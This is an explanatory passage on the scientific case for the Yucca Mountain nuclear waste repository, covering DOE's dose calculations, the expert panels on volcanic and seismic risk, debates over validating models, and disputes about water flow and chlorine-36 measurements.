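1 − (1 − 0.000000017)^10,000 ≈ 0.00017,

or about 1 in 6,000. If it gave the RMEI 1,000 mrem a year from then on, it would add 0.00017 × 1,000 = 0.17 mrem to the expected dose in year 10,000. That is barely 1% of the 15 mrem limit, though people in the unlucky future would receive 67 times the limit.

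The event would exceed the limit by itself only if it caused a dose of more than about 88,000 mrem a year. By the EPA's risk factor, each year at that dose carries roughly a 5% chance of fatal cancer.

The mean is affected more than the median by runs with high doses, but it still weights each outcome by its probability. An outcome with a 1-in-10 chance can dominate the mean, while one with a 1-in-6,000 chance has to be enormous to affect it much. This is reasonable for measuring someone's overall risk of cancer, but less helpful to a reader who wants to know how high the dose could get.

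DOE reported the 5th and 95th percentiles of the 300 expected doses, each of which was already an average over chance events. The 95th percentile therefore reflects pessimistic values for inputs such as corrosion rates, not the dose in the 5% of futures with the most harmful chance events. The EPA's 1985 rule made rare disasters more visible because it directly limited the probability of large releases.

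### The results

DOE's mean dose stayed far below both limits.

| | First 10,000 years | 10,000 to 1 million years |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 15 mrem a year | 100 mrem a year |
| DOE's highest mean dose | 0.2 to 0.3 mrem a year | 2 mrem a year |
| Largest contributors | Technetium-99, about 0.1 mrem | Plutonium-242 and neptunium-237, together about 1 mrem |
| NRC staff's own estimate | 0.14 mrem a year | 2.5 mrem a year |

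In its documents, the NRC rounds the first result to 0.2 in one place and 0.3 in another. DOE assumed a crew would drill the stylised borehole 200,000 years after closure, and the mean dose for that case was about 0.01 mrem a year.

Earthquake shaking and magma in the tunnels account for most of the dose in both periods. DOE assumed that a damaging earthquake would harm every package in the same way, and that magma entering any tunnel would fill all the tunnels and destroy every package. An eruption contributes only about a thousandth as much to the dose as magma that stays underground, because it would throw out the contents of just a few packages. The case with no disruption contributes nothing in the first 20,000 years.

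For the period after 10,000 years, the mean dose is highest, at 2 mrem, in year one million. The compliance period ends there, but the dose might keep rising. Nevada had asked the NRC for the option of looking beyond one million years in this situation.

The results vary widely between samples, but the mean limits how many can be high. If 300 expected doses average 2 mrem at a given time, they total 600 mrem, so at most six of them can reach 100 mrem at that time. For the first 10,000 years, a mean of 0.3 mrem likewise allows at most six to reach the 15 mrem limit.

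This spread leaves out uncertainty about how often earthquakes of each size occur, because DOE used a single average curve for those frequencies. Helton and Sallaberry, in *Incorporation of Seismic Hazard Curve Uncertainty*, later showed how to include this uncertainty in the same calculation. Leaving it out probably affects the mean less than the spread, because errors in either direction partly cancel in an average. But the percentiles DOE published were probably too close together.

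Uncertainty can also make the highest mean dose look too low. Brief peaks, such as those caused by a changing climate, come at different times in different samples, so they average out. Modellers call this risk dilution, and it means an applicant could lower its calculated dose by claiming to know less about when packages will fail. Sandia checked for this by comparing the model with a version that had fewer cautious assumptions. The *Total System Performance Assessment Model/Analysis for the License Application* reports no undue dilution, and finds that the cautious assumptions had overstated the dose, especially from earthquake shaking. This evidence is useful, but it comes from the team that built the model.

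The NRC staff provided a more independent check by building a much simpler calculation, and most of its results were within a factor of two of DOE's. That makes a serious programming error unlikely. But the staff used the simpler calculation mainly to test whether they understood why DOE's model gave the doses it did, and they based it on much of the same information. If that information was wrong about how Alloy 22 behaves over 500,000 years, both calculations could be wrong.

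### Three answers for one mountain

The 2008 result came from the last of seven assessments described by Rechard (2014) in *Results from past performance assessments for the Yucca Mountain disposal system*, four early ones between 1984 and 1995 and three major ones afterwards. The early assessments calculated total releases over 10,000 years, as the EPA's general standard then required, so their results can't be compared with the later doses. The major assessments supported DOE's review of whether the project was viable (1998), its recommendation of the site (2001 to 2002) and its licence application (2008).

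DOE's successive assessments projected widely different peak doses. In 1998 DOE expected that, some 300,000 years after closure, people about 20 km away might receive roughly as much radiation from the repository as from natural background. Its 2002 environmental impact statement put the peak at around 150 mrem a year, after nearly half a million years. By 2008 the projected peak was 2 mrem a year. The calculations aren't strictly comparable, since DOE changed the location of the exposed person and many other details. But most of the mountain's relevant properties stayed the same throughout, while the repository's design and DOE's beliefs about the mountain changed.

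The 1998 packages had a thick outer layer of ordinary steel around a thinner layer of Alloy 22, and the basic design had no drip shields. DOE then moved the Alloy 22 to the outside, put stainless steel inside it, and added titanium drip shields. The 2008 application kept this arrangement of metals, so the further fall from 150 to 2 mrem came mostly from changes to the models and their data. Longer-lasting packages probably explain much of this fall. If general corrosion opens only a tenth of them in a million years, much less waste escapes, and it escapes later.

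Modellers often start with pessimistic assumptions and replace them as measurements come in, so a falling estimate can reflect honest progress. DOE had several more years of corrosion tests by 2008. However, an applicant also has a strong reason to refine the assumptions that hurt its case before the ones that help it. The figures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The estimated peak dose fell about 75-fold in six years, a larger factor than DOE's 50-fold margin below the 100 mrem limit. This gives some idea of how much a change of model can matter. The 2002 peak would have exceeded that limit, which the EPA adopted in 2008. Sampling 392 inputs measures the uncertainty within one version of the model, but gives little idea of how far the next version might move the estimate in either direction.

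### How much depends on the metal

Critics have long argued that Yucca Mountain relies on its packages and shields, and that the rock does little. The law requires several barriers but doesn't specify how much each must contribute. The NRC's older general rules for repositories set separate tests, such as a package lifetime of 300 to 1,000 years, but the NRC dropped these tests for Yucca Mountain. DOE only had to identify its barriers, describe what each could do and support the description.

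In DOE's account, the rock plays a substantial role. Less than 1% of the rain on the ridge drips into an undamaged tunnel in the first 10,000 years. Below the tunnels, the rock and the valley gravels hold back plutonium, americium and other nuclides for many thousands of years. NRC staff acknowledged that the packages keep in most of the waste for the whole million years, but argued that this does not reduce the rock's ability to limit releases if the packages fail.

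The rock has value as a spare barrier even while the main one is working, but how much it helps depends on the nuclide. It helps least against technetium, which contributes most to the dose in the first 10,000 years and can reach the water table within years in some places. During that period, the metal is the main barrier between the technetium and people.

The metal barriers also depend on each other. Localised corrosion threatens the packages mainly in the first 12,000 years, but DOE could treat it as unlikely during that time because the shields would keep the packages dry. The NRC staff concluded for the same reason that the exact amount of dripping in the first 10,000 years was unimportant. DOE planned to install the shields only shortly before closure, about a century after work began, so both conclusions depend on a future government paying for the shields.

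DOE's case for magma in the tunnels gives a rough idea of what would happen if the metal failed early. It assumes that every package and shield is useless from the moment the magma arrives. In year 10,000 this case contributes a little under 0.1 mrem to the mean. If the chance that magma has arrived by then is about 0.00017, the average dose in the futures where it has arrived is a little under

0.1 / 0.00017 ≈ 590 mrem a year.

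That is almost 40 times the limit for the period. The estimate is crude, partly because it uses an assumed rate. It is also pushed up by DOE's assumption that water would reach every package after magma did, which removes some of the rock's protection, and pushed down by rust inside the ruined packages, which still holds back some of the waste. But the estimate suggests that the rock could not have kept the dose below 15 mrem if all the packages had failed within the first few thousand years.

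Much of the uncertainty in the dose also came from the metal, Alloy 22, which DOE had tested for only a few years. Helton and colleagues ranked the uncertain inputs by their effect on the expected dose over a million years. The top three were the stress at which Alloy 22 starts to crack, the yearly rate at which magma reaches the repository, and how strongly the corrosion of Alloy 22 depends on temperature.

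## Expert judgment where the data ran out

The yearly rate at which magma reaches the repository was one of the three inputs that most affected DOE's dose estimate, and nobody can measure it. DOE took the rate from a panel of ten earth scientists, who expressed their judgments as probabilities. DOE also relied on panels of specialists to estimate how often earthquakes would occur and how strongly they would shake the ground.

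### Too few volcanoes

Volcanoes have erupted in three places near the mountain in the last 1.1 million years. Four cones formed in Crater Flat, a basin west of the ridge, about 1.1 million years ago, and two formed at Sleeping Butte about 350,000 years ago, according to *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis Update (PVHA-U) for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, which DOE completed in 2008. The youngest volcano, Lathrop Wells, is eight miles south of the mountain. The geologist Eugene Smith told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that it last erupted some 70,000 to 80,000 years ago.

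The simplest way to turn this record into a probability is to assume that eruptions strike at random across a region:

yearly chance of a hit = (eruptions ÷ years) × (area of repository ÷ area of region).

Suppose that the region covers 2,000 square kilometres and the repository covers 5 (both figures are invented). Three eruptions in a million years then give a yearly chance of 0.75 in 100 million that an eruption hits the repository. But if each of the four cones in Crater Flat was a separate eruption, there were six eruptions, and the chance is 1.5 in 100 million. DOE could legally ignore an event with a yearly chance below 1 in 100 million, so how a geologist groups the four cones could determine whether DOE had to consider an eruption.

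Even if everyone agreed that there had been three eruptions, that is too few to estimate the rate precisely. A million years would have about a 5% chance of producing three or more eruptions if the true average were 0.8 per million years, and about the same chance of producing three or fewer if it were 7.8. The record is compatible with any rate in this roughly tenfold range.

Geologists disagree about how far back to count eruptions, how many old volcanoes lie hidden under sediment, and where the next one is likely to form. Magma can travel sideways through the rock in sheets called dikes, so magma from a volcano several kilometres away might still reach the tunnels.

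### How an elicitation works

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining probability judgments from specialists and combining them. The NRC's staff explained when they would consider it suitable for nuclear waste. Kotra, Lee and colleagues (1996), in *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation*, advised DOE to consider it if at least one of these conditions held:

- DOE could not reasonably obtain the data, or the analysis was impractical;
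- the uncertainties were large and mattered to compliance;
- more than one conceptual model fitted the data;
- someone had to judge whether a simplifying assumption was cautious enough.

They warned that elicitation was no substitute for data that DOE could reasonably collect. They also wrote that following the procedure would not guarantee that the NRC would accept the result, though a badly run elicitation would cast doubt on it. The NRC's staff had already complained that DOE's 1988 plan for studying the site relied too heavily on elicitation, and others had faulted DOE for eliciting judgments almost entirely from its own scientists and contractors.

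The procedure has nine steps. *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Coppersmith and Perman, 1996) describes how the volcanic panel followed a draft of the procedure over about 18 months.

1. Define the question. The panel had to judge how often, per year, magma would enter the repository over the next 10,000 years.
2. Choose experts who know the subject, hold a range of views, disclose conflicts of interest and agree to put their names to their answers. A specialist in probability and a generalist, who knows how the analysis will use the answers, work alongside them.
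3. Break the question into smaller ones, such as how many times each volcano has erupted.
4. Give everyone the same information. The ten experts attended four workshops and went on two field trips, where outside scientists argued for competing interpretations.
5. Train the experts to state their uncertainty as probabilities and to recognise common biases.
6. Interview each expert privately.
7. Show the experts what their answers imply, and let them revise.
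8. Combine the answers, but keep each one on record. If opinions differ widely, show how much the difference matters.
9. Write down the reasoning.

If new information could change the experts' minds, DOE was supposed to update the results. In 2024 the NRC published more general advice, *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*.

The volcanologists did not have to guess the final number. Each of them listed alternative models and gave each a weight, and analysts calculated the rate that followed from every combination. For example, an expert might give 70% weight to a model that implies 0.5 in 100 million and 30% to one that implies 3 in 100 million. That expert's mean is

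0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.25 in 100 million,

which is more than twice the rate in the model the expert prefers.

### Ten answers

The results below come from *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*. Each figure is the number of chances in 100 million that magma will enter the repository in a given year.

| Expert | Mean | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wendell Duffield | 0.16 | 0.009 to 0.43 |
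| Alexander McBirney | 0.43 | 0.07 to 1.8 |
| George Walker | 0.58 | 0.10 to 1.5 |
| Mel Kuntz | 0.99 | 0.03 to 3.1 |
| Bruce Crowe | 1.1 | 0.07 to 3.5 |
| Richard Carlson | 1.4 | 0.10 to 4.5 |
| Richard Fisher | 1.8 | 0.34 to 4.1 |
| Michael Sheridan | 1.8 | 0.29 to 4.7 |
| William Hackett | 3.0 | 0.56 to 7.8 |
| George Thompson | 3.3 | 0.72 to 7.4 |
| All ten combined | 1.5 | 0.05 to 4.9 |

The highest mean is about 20 times the lowest. Duffield thought that the most recent past was by far the best guide and that eruptions would mostly stay in Crater Flat. Thompson allowed for as many hidden eruptions as visible ones.

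However, differences between the experts account for only about a third of the variance. The other two-thirds comes from each expert's uncertainty about his own answer, and the largest part of that comes from estimating a rate from so few eruptions.

The combined mean is only one and a half times the legal threshold, and four of the ten experts had means below it. When the analysts reran the calculation with eruptions as points instead of dikes, the mean fell to 0.57 in 100 million, below the threshold. That version is less realistic, but a mean that low would have allowed DOE to leave volcanism out of its analysis of the first 10,000 years instead of having to model it.

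Later DOE documents put the mean at 1.6 or 1.7 in 100 million per year, probably because the planned layout of the tunnels had changed. A fact sheet for the public from the Yucca Mountain Project gave the chance as about one in 63 million per year, or a 99.9999984% chance that nothing would happen. Seven decimal places suggest far more precision than the estimate had, since its 90% interval spans a factor of 90. The yearly figure also makes the risk look small, although it adds up to about 1.6% over a million years.

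### Combining the answers

Suppose that three experts put the yearly chance of an event at 1, 10 and 100 in a billion. The arithmetic mean is

(1 + 10 + 100) / 3 = 37 in a billion,

and the geometric mean is

(1 × 10 × 100)^(1/3) = 10 in a billion.

The legal threshold for ignoring an event is also 10 in a billion. The arithmetic mean is nearly four times that threshold, and the geometric mean is equal to it. If the first expert had said 0.5 instead of 1, the arithmetic mean would hardly have changed, but the geometric mean would have fallen to about 8, low enough for DOE to drop the event.

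The arithmetic mean follows from treating each expert as equally likely to be right. If there is a one-in-three chance that the rate is 100, that possibility alone contributes 33 to the average. Using it fits the rest of the Yucca Mountain analysis, in which DOE compares a mean dose with the limit. But one expert with a very high estimate can largely determine the result. If the third expert said 1,000 instead of 100, the arithmetic mean would rise to 337, but the geometric mean would rise to only about 22.

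The geometric mean is closer to the typical opinion, but a single expert who says that the event is impossible brings it to zero, whatever the others think. For a safety decision, that seems worse than being too sensitive to high estimates.

When the NRC asked a panel of experts how often pipes in nuclear reactors would break, the group's estimate depended more on how the analysts combined the experts' answers than on anything else they varied, including their correction for overconfidence. Geometric means gave results close to the median opinion and to operating experience, while arithmetic means gave much higher ones. The agency declined to recommend one set of estimates for every use.

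The organisers of the volcanic study gave all ten experts equal weight and averaged their distributions, which gave an arithmetic mean of 1.5 in 100 million. The geometric mean of the ten individual means is about 1.1 in 100 million, so either method would have kept magma in the analysis. But the geometric mean falls to about 0.95 in 100 million if either Thompson or Hackett is left out, while the arithmetic mean stays above 1 in 100 million whichever expert is left out.

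### The earthquake panels

Seismologists had used expert panels since the early 1980s, and their experience influenced how DOE designed the volcanic study. The government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked experts individually about the earthquake hazard at 69 reactor sites in the eastern United States. The Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies fund, covered 56 of the same sites using six teams that met at workshops. Kotra and colleagues report that the two projects used essentially the same data but reached significantly different results, mainly because they combined the experts' judgments differently.

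The institute also convened seven geologists and seismologists to judge how far movement on faults might shift the rock at Yucca Mountain. Coppersmith and Perman cite this 1993 study as one of the models for the volcanic panel. From this and many other studies, they concluded that organisers should give all the experts the same data, let them challenge each other in workshops, and then interview them separately.

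DOE's own seismic study, later in the 1990s, was larger. Six teams of three specialists judged where and how often earthquakes would occur and how large they would be, and seven more experts judged how strongly the ground would shake. The average curve in DOE's dose calculation came from this study.

At very low probabilities, the seismic results became hard to believe. The experts had described the uncertainty in ground motion with distributions that had no upper limit, so the calculated shaking grew stronger as the probability fell, until it exceeded anything instruments had recorded. DOE later reduced the most extreme values, partly because the rock at the repository's depth is more than 10 million years old and shows none of the damage that such shaking would have caused.

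### What drilling changed

In 1999 an aerial survey found magnetic anomalies suggesting that more volcanoes lay buried near the mountain than the 1996 panel had considered. DOE convened a new elicitation in 2004, mainly to find out how much this mattered. DOE paused the elicitation to collect better data, and by 2006 it had detailed magnetic maps, drilling results and dates for the buried rock.

Most of the buried volcanic rock was more than 5 million years old. According to *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation* (2008), the youngest buried group was about 3.9 million years old and lay 20 to 25 km south of the mountain. The new data also showed that volcanoes in the last 5 million years had formed only to the south and west, which helps predict where the next one might appear.

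The range of estimates grew wider, even though the experts had learned more about the past. The new 90% interval ran from about 0.06 to 10 in 100 million, so its upper end was roughly 170 times its lower end, compared with 90 times in 1996. The mean rose slightly and the median fell slightly. The experts now considered more ways volcanism might behave over time and more complicated shapes for the magma.

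In 1996 the experts had formally assessed only the next 10,000 years. The updated study also required them to consider a million years, and at least one of them used different models for the two periods. In his account, eruptions near the mountain come in cycles with long gaps between them. Over 10,000 years, either the present cycle continues or the region is in a gap, but over a million years a new cycle could also begin elsewhere, with larger eruptions.

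DOE submitted its licence application in June 2008, three months before the final report on the update. The application's dose calculation still used the 1996 estimate, and extended it to a period 100 times longer than the panel had assessed. The small change in the mean suggests that using the older estimate did little harm for the first 10,000 years, but it is less reassuring about the rest of the million years.

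### Objections to the panels

DOE paid for the volcanic study, and its staff helped select the experts. One panel member, Bruce Crowe, came from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had studied the local volcanoes for DOE for years. Smith and Chih-Hsiang Ho, both from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, presented their views at a workshop but were not on the panel. Some of the outside presenters had been invited to join the panel but could not accept because of potential conflicts of interest.

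Crowe's membership does not appear to have lowered the result. Without him, the combined mean would still be about 1.5 in 100 million. The absence of people with very different views is a more serious concern. Smith thought the magma came from deeper in the Earth than federal scientists believed and that its source was still there, so the old volcanoes or new ones could erupt.

The organisers tried to test whether the choice of experts mattered by simulating 1,000 new panels, each made up of ten names drawn at random from the original ten, with repeats allowed. The result was stable, and they concluded that a fresh study would probably give much the same answer. But this test assumes that the ten represent the whole field, which is the point in dispute. The Las Vegas Sun's *Panel reiterates chances slim of volcano affecting Yucca* (2005) reported that William Hinze, a geophysicist on an NRC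 advisory panel, said most scientifically acceptable estimates lay between 1 and 10 in 100 million. One extra panel member at the top of that range would have raised the 1996 mean by half, to 2.2 in 100 million.

The experts' answers were not independent. They had read the same papers, visited the same volcanoes and worked with the same analysts, so ten similar answers are weaker evidence than ten separate measurements. Averaging the experts' probability distributions can't correct a mistake that all ten share, but it addresses part of the problem by keeping the uncertainty from shrinking as the panel grows. The combined interval has a larger ratio of upper to lower bound than nine of the ten individual intervals.

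Overconfidence is harder to assess. Duffield was 95% sure that the rate was below 0.43 in 100 million, while Hackett was 95% sure that it was above 0.56 in 100 million. Their 90% intervals don't overlap, so at least one of them must miss the true rate. One miss is weak evidence of overconfidence, because about one in ten such intervals should miss even when experts judge their uncertainty well. The wider range in the update is better evidence that the first panel had considered too few possibilities.

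The NRC's staff had feared that DOE would use judgment to avoid collecting data. Coppersmith and Perman reply that scientists use judgment to interpret data, however much they have, and that scarce data should lead to wider ranges. This is true of the eruption rate, because nobody can produce more eruptions to count, but it is less convincing for buried volcanoes. In 1996 the experts were guessing how many there were, and Walker allowed for up to four times as many hidden eruptions as visible ones. They could have learned much more from magnetic surveys and drilling.

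DOE did eventually drill. The 1996 report gave each expert's assumptions about hidden volcanoes, not just a single unexplained probability, so anyone could compare those assumptions with what the drillers found and more easily see what should change.

### Are expert risk estimates accurate?

Nobody can wait long enough to check an estimated rate of about one event in 60 million years. Whether to trust the estimate depends partly on how well experts estimate other risks, and there is little evidence about that.

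Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, reviewed research on expert judgments of major accidents and found it plausible that experts deserve special weight, but only where people understand the local causes well, as an engineer does when calculating whether a bridge will hold. Experts have the least advantage where there is little relevant history and the causes are unclear. Volcanism near Yucca Mountain comes close to that description, given the dispute over where the magma originates.

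Studies comparing experts with lay people have not settled whether experts estimate risk more accurately. Rae and Alexander discuss an earlier review of eight such studies, none of which had measured the accuracy of the experts' estimates. The studies showed only that the two groups gave different answers, which differences in age, sex or education might have explained. The experts also often disagreed with each other, which suggests that many of them were wrong.

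One proposed remedy is to test the experts first. The organisers ask questions whose answers they know but the experts don't, then give more weight to the judgments of those who do well. A volcanologist who is 90% sure of each answer should be right about nine times in ten. Supporters argue that someone who judges their own uncertainty well on the test questions will also do so on the real one. Critics reply that the test may favour experts who are good with probabilities over those who know more about volcanoes. After 25 years, researchers still disagree about how well this works.

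The volcanic study weighted its experts' judgments equally, and the evidence gives little reason to object. Rae and Alexander conclude that combining several experts' judgments can improve an estimate, and that nobody has shown that complicated ways of combining them work better than simple ones. This supports the method, but the panel's estimate could still be far from the true rate.

However, DOE's estimate of how often magma would enter the tunnels would have to be far too low for the repository to exceed its limits. In DOE's calculation, magma in the tunnels adds a little under 0.1 mrem to the mean dose in year 10,000. The rate would need to be about 150 times higher for magma alone to reach the 15 mrem limit. Magma would then hit the repository about every 400,000 years, almost as often as volcanoes have erupted anywhere near the mountain. After year 10,000, even if magma caused the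 entire 2 mrem peak, the rate would have to be at least 50 times higher to reach the 100 mrem limit. Such a rate is more than eight times the upper end of the wider range from the update.

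## Whether the models could be tested

Nobody can compare DOE's dose estimates with real doses, because those would occur thousands of years from now. But scientists could compare parts of the model with measurements, and some results forced large changes. Philosophers and hydrologists disagreed about how much even a good match would prove.

### Why a match is not proof

In 1986 DOE defined a validated model as one that "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argued that nobody can establish this for a model of a natural system.

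Suppose that a model M, together with background assumptions A about the rock and the instruments, implies an observation O. If scientists observe something else, then M or A is wrong, though they may not be able to tell which. If they do observe O, M may still be false, because a different model may also imply O or because two errors in M may cancel out. Inferring M from O is a fallacy called affirming the consequent.

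Proof is possible in mathematics because the symbols mean only what people have defined them to mean. A model of a mountain can't be proved in this way because it also depends on facts about the rock, and nobody has all of them. Modellers measure small samples, which involves further assumptions, and apply the results to blocks that may be kilometres across. They can't drill everywhere, partly because enough boreholes would change how water moves through the rock.

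On this view, a matching observation confirms a model only to some degree, and many varied observations confirm it more than a few similar ones. Probability theory shows when a match is informative:

new odds = old odds × (chance of O if the model is right ÷ chance of O if its rival is right).

If a model and its rival both assign an observation a 90% chance, making that observation doesn't change the odds between them. If the rival assigns it only a 9% chance, the odds in the model's favour rise tenfold.

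Oreskes and colleagues also distrusted calibration, in which modellers adjust the inputs until the output fits the data. New data usually require further adjustments, so the fit is partly forced. Even a model that fits the past may fail later, because a small error can grow over time or the system can change. They cite a review of five groundwater models whose forecasts hydrologists had checked against later events, and none of the five had predicted accurately.

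The paper itself says that nobody can verify any scientific hypothesis, so its logical argument applies to bridges and medicines as much as to repositories. It adds that the argument probably applies to many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models too. The stronger, practical objection to the Yucca Mountain models is that they extrapolate very far and nobody will be able to correct them along the way. The paper concludes that models are useful mainly for guiding research. Its premises don't support that conclusion, because people can reasonably act on a model they cannot prove.

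### The dispute among hydrologists

Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, had already argued that scientists can test and refute a groundwater model but never prove it. They used an aquifer in South Dakota, salt beds in New Mexico and a valley in California to show that more than one set of inputs can fit the same observations.

They wanted hydrologists to drop the word "validation" because it gives the public false confidence. The U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) told its staff to adopt their vocabulary in *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993). The agency added that using different words would not change how much confidence a model deserved.

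The French hydrologist Ghislain de Marsily and two colleagues disagreed, as Andréassian (2023) recounts in *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*. They pointed out that groundwater models rest on the conservation of mass and on Darcy's law, which relates the flow of water to differences in pressure, and that nobody seriously doubts either. The remaining uncertainty is about the layout and properties of the rock. Modellers can test their assumptions about these by predicting data that they did not use for calibration, and each success justifies more confidence. Konikow and Bredehoeft agreed that it was useful to check old predictions, so the disagreement was partly about the word "validation".

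Andréassian also quotes a 1996 definition that comes close to a compromise. Under this definition, a model is validated for a site if its predictions for a period outside the calibration data fall within acceptable limits. This test works for a river or a well field, where the data can be collected within years, but not for a repository's most important predictions, which concern a period from which nobody will ever have data.

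### Three critics of the repository

In *Burying Uncertainty* (1993), Kristin Shrader-Frechette, a philosopher who co-wrote the 1994 paper, accused DOE's assessors of treating results that were merely consistent with the rules as evidence of compliance. She also objected that they "verified" one computer program by comparing it with another, which can't show that either matches the mountain.

Shrader-Frechette's main evidence that such errors matter is Maxey Flats, a low-level waste site in Kentucky. Its operators said plutonium would take 24,000 years to move half an inch, but it travelled two miles within ten years. She puts the error at a factor of a million, but these figures imply a factor of about 600 million. She also cites WASH-1400, an American study of reactor safety. Dutch researchers compared its estimates for seven kinds of subsystem failure with operating records, and all seven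 recorded values fell outside its 90% ranges.

In *Risk Estimation and Expert Judgment* (1992), she wrote that current knowledge could not support predictions even for 1,000 years. Her argument applies to every deep repository. She cites Maxey Flats, but acknowledges that workers there buried waste in shale without canisters, so the case is better evidence that confident experts can be very wrong than that DOE was. She wanted to keep the waste in monitored storage for about a century while research continued, but storage also depends on human institutions, which she calls fragile and short-lived.

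Rodney Ewing, then a geologist at the University of Michigan, argued more narrowly that the uncertainty in DOE's analysis might be too large to tell a repository that met the limits from one that didn't. The analysis used thousands of variables, many of them set by expert panels. According to Ross-Flanigan (2000), in *Expert suggests way of assessing safety of nuclear waste disposal site*, he did not call the site unsafe. He wanted regulators to keep the analysis but also judge each barrier separately. He compared relying on the analysis alone to boarding a new aircraft that engineers had modelled but never flown.

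Reactor engineers use similar methods, but they can correct their estimates when equipment fails. Ewing (2003) noted in *Performance Assessments of Geologic Repositories for High-Level Nuclear Waste* that repositories provide little experience of that kind.

Allison Macfarlane, a geologist who later chaired the NRC, argued in *Underlying Yucca Mountain* (2003) that as the rock turned out to be more complicated, officials changed the rules and relied more on metal barriers. For example, scientists had expected plutonium to stay near the waste because it hardly dissolves, but in the 1990s researchers found that it could travel long distances on colloids in groundwater at the nearby bomb testing range.

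Macfarlane also thought that the NRC's switch from separate tests to a single dose calculation could hide the weaknesses of individual models. By then, the canisters accounted for more than 99% of the site's ability to isolate waste over 10,000 years in DOE's results. Her objection was to this site and how the government chose it, and she pointed to Finland's programme as a better one.

### How much water flows through the mountain

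Hydrologists revised one important input repeatedly. The table gives estimates of the average flow of water at the repository's depth.

| Year | Millimetres a year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 6 | Water goes mostly straight down, much of it through cracks |
| 1984 | 0.5 | A softer layer above the repository diverts most of it sideways |
| 1991 | 1 | The same, with a wide allowance for uncertainty |
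| 2003 | 5 | Water runs down a small share of the cracks |
| 2008 | 22 | A wetter future climate |

The last figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because it describes a wetter climate than today's.

Data supported the low estimate of the 1980s. *Unsaturated flow modeling in performance assessments for the Yucca Mountain disposal system* (Rechard, Birkholzer and colleagues, 2013) reports that the pores in rock samples were only 50 to 70% full of water, and that Sandia's simulations could match this only if the flow was 0.5 mm a year or less. But models at the time assumed that water stayed in the pores until they were nearly full. If water runs down cracks and hardly wets the rock on either side, a much larger flow fits the same measurements. Conservation of mass and Darcy's law could not establish which path the water took.

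Evidence for flow in cracks had built up by 1991, and DOE began running a second model that assumed it. Later measurements found more water entering the ground than the pores of the repository rock could carry. In *Development of the Conceptual Model of Unsaturated Zone Hydrology at Yucca Mountain*, Flint, Flint and colleagues remark that the simple model of 1983 was perhaps closer to the view in 2000 than any model in between. In *Water Flow in the Unsaturated Zone at Yucca Mountain* (2003), Bodvarsson put the average at about 5 mm, ten times the 1984 figure. By then scientists had studied more than 60 deep boreholes and two large tunnels, but they still didn't know which cracks carried the water.

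So testing worked, in the sense that data overturned a mistaken model. But that took more than a decade, and the model had matched the best measurements available when scientists proposed it.

### Bomb fallout in the tunnel

In the 1950s, nuclear tests in the Pacific turned some of the chlorine in seawater into chlorine-36, a radioactive isotope that fell with rain around the world. Rock that contains an unusually large amount of it has probably been in contact with rain that fell after the tests.

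In April 1996 the Las Vegas Sun reported that scientists from Los Alamos National Laboratory had found chlorine-36 from nuclear bomb tests at five places along the first 3,400 metres of the exploratory tunnel. They eventually tested 288 samples, and 37 exceeded the threshold for bomb fallout, 1,250 atoms of chlorine-36 per million billion atoms of chlorine. Some water had apparently sunk 200 to 300 metres in about 50 years, or at least 4 metres a year.

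A calculation shows why this was a surprise. If 1 mm of water a year moves through pores, and water fills a tenth of the rock's volume, the water advances 10 mm a year and takes 30,000 years to sink 300 metres. The samples without fallout did seem to hold water between a few thousand and several hundred thousand years old. The Los Alamos scientists' computer model agreed with these ages, but they wrote in *Chlorine-36 investigations of groundwater infiltration in the Exploratory Studies Facility* that the agreement did "not validate the interpretations".

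DOE asked the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) to check the finding, with help from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and others. They drilled 50 new boreholes in two zones where Los Alamos had found high values. *Chlorine-36 Validation Study at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (USGS, 2006) reports the results. The University of Nevada, Las Vegas, then took new samples, which Cizdziel (2006) describes in *Bomb-Pulse Chlorine-36 at the Proposed Yucca Mountain Repository Horizon*.

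| Who measured, and what | Samples | Result (threshold 1,250) |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, tunnel walls | 288 | 37 above the threshold |
| USGS and Livermore, new boreholes | 34 | 137 to 615 |
| USGS and Livermore, core from a side tunnel | 6 | 226 to 717 |
| Los Alamos, core from the same side tunnel | 7 | 1,016 to 8,558 |
| University of Nevada, tunnel rock | 7 | One above, at 1,590 |

Sampling location does not easily explain the conflict, because both groups used core from the same side tunnel. The measuring instruments were not an obvious cause either, since the results agreed when the USGS prepared samples and both laboratories processed them. The remaining explanations were contamination or differences in how the rock was prepared. In Livermore's first attempt, for instance, grinding the samples released so much old chloride that it would have hidden any fallout.

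Cizdziel concluded that the university team had too few results to decide between the two sides. Readings from its first laboratory were impossibly high, and after moving to another, the team had time to analyse only seven tunnel samples. Most of the original rock was gone. Rodents had infested a trailer that held some of what remained, and someone had sprayed it with chlorine bleach, which made the samples useless.

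Tritium, another product of the bomb tests, gives the Los Alamos view some support. Readings in one tunnel reached 10.3 tritium units, above the levels at which the USGS (2.0) and Los Alamos (1.4) counted water as modern. I think it likely that some water moves fast, but it is still unclear how widely this happens.

The finding is about how fast a small amount of water moves and gives little information about the total amount. DOE changed its models to include fast paths, so the unresolved dispute probably has little effect on the 2008 dose estimate. The dispute also shows that a direct test can fail to give an answer when the measurement is in doubt.

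### The emails and the second infiltration model

In March 2005 DOE announced that it had found emails in which USGS employees appeared to admit inventing records. The employees wrote the emails between 1998 and 2000, while working on the infiltration estimates. One said he had made up the dates on which he installed some computer programs. The records belonged to the project's quality assurance system, which was supposed to let anyone trace a result back to its data and software.

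DOE reviewed the work and reported in 2006 that independent evidence supported the infiltration estimates. Federal prosecutors declined to bring charges. But DOE could hardly rely on estimates backed by invented records in a licensing hearing, so it had Sandia build a new infiltration model.

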